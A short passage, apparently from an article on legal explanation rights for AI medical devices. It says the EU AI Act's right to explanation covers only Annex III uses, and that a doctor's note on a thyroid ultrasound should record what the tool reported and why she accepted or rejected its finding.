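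Ankolekar also cites the AI Act's right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. That right applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage, so it won't cover most AI medical devices. For the patient with the thyroid nodule, the doctor's own note is likely to be the best explanation available. It should state what she saw on the ultrasound, what the tool reported and why she accepted or rejected the tool's finding.
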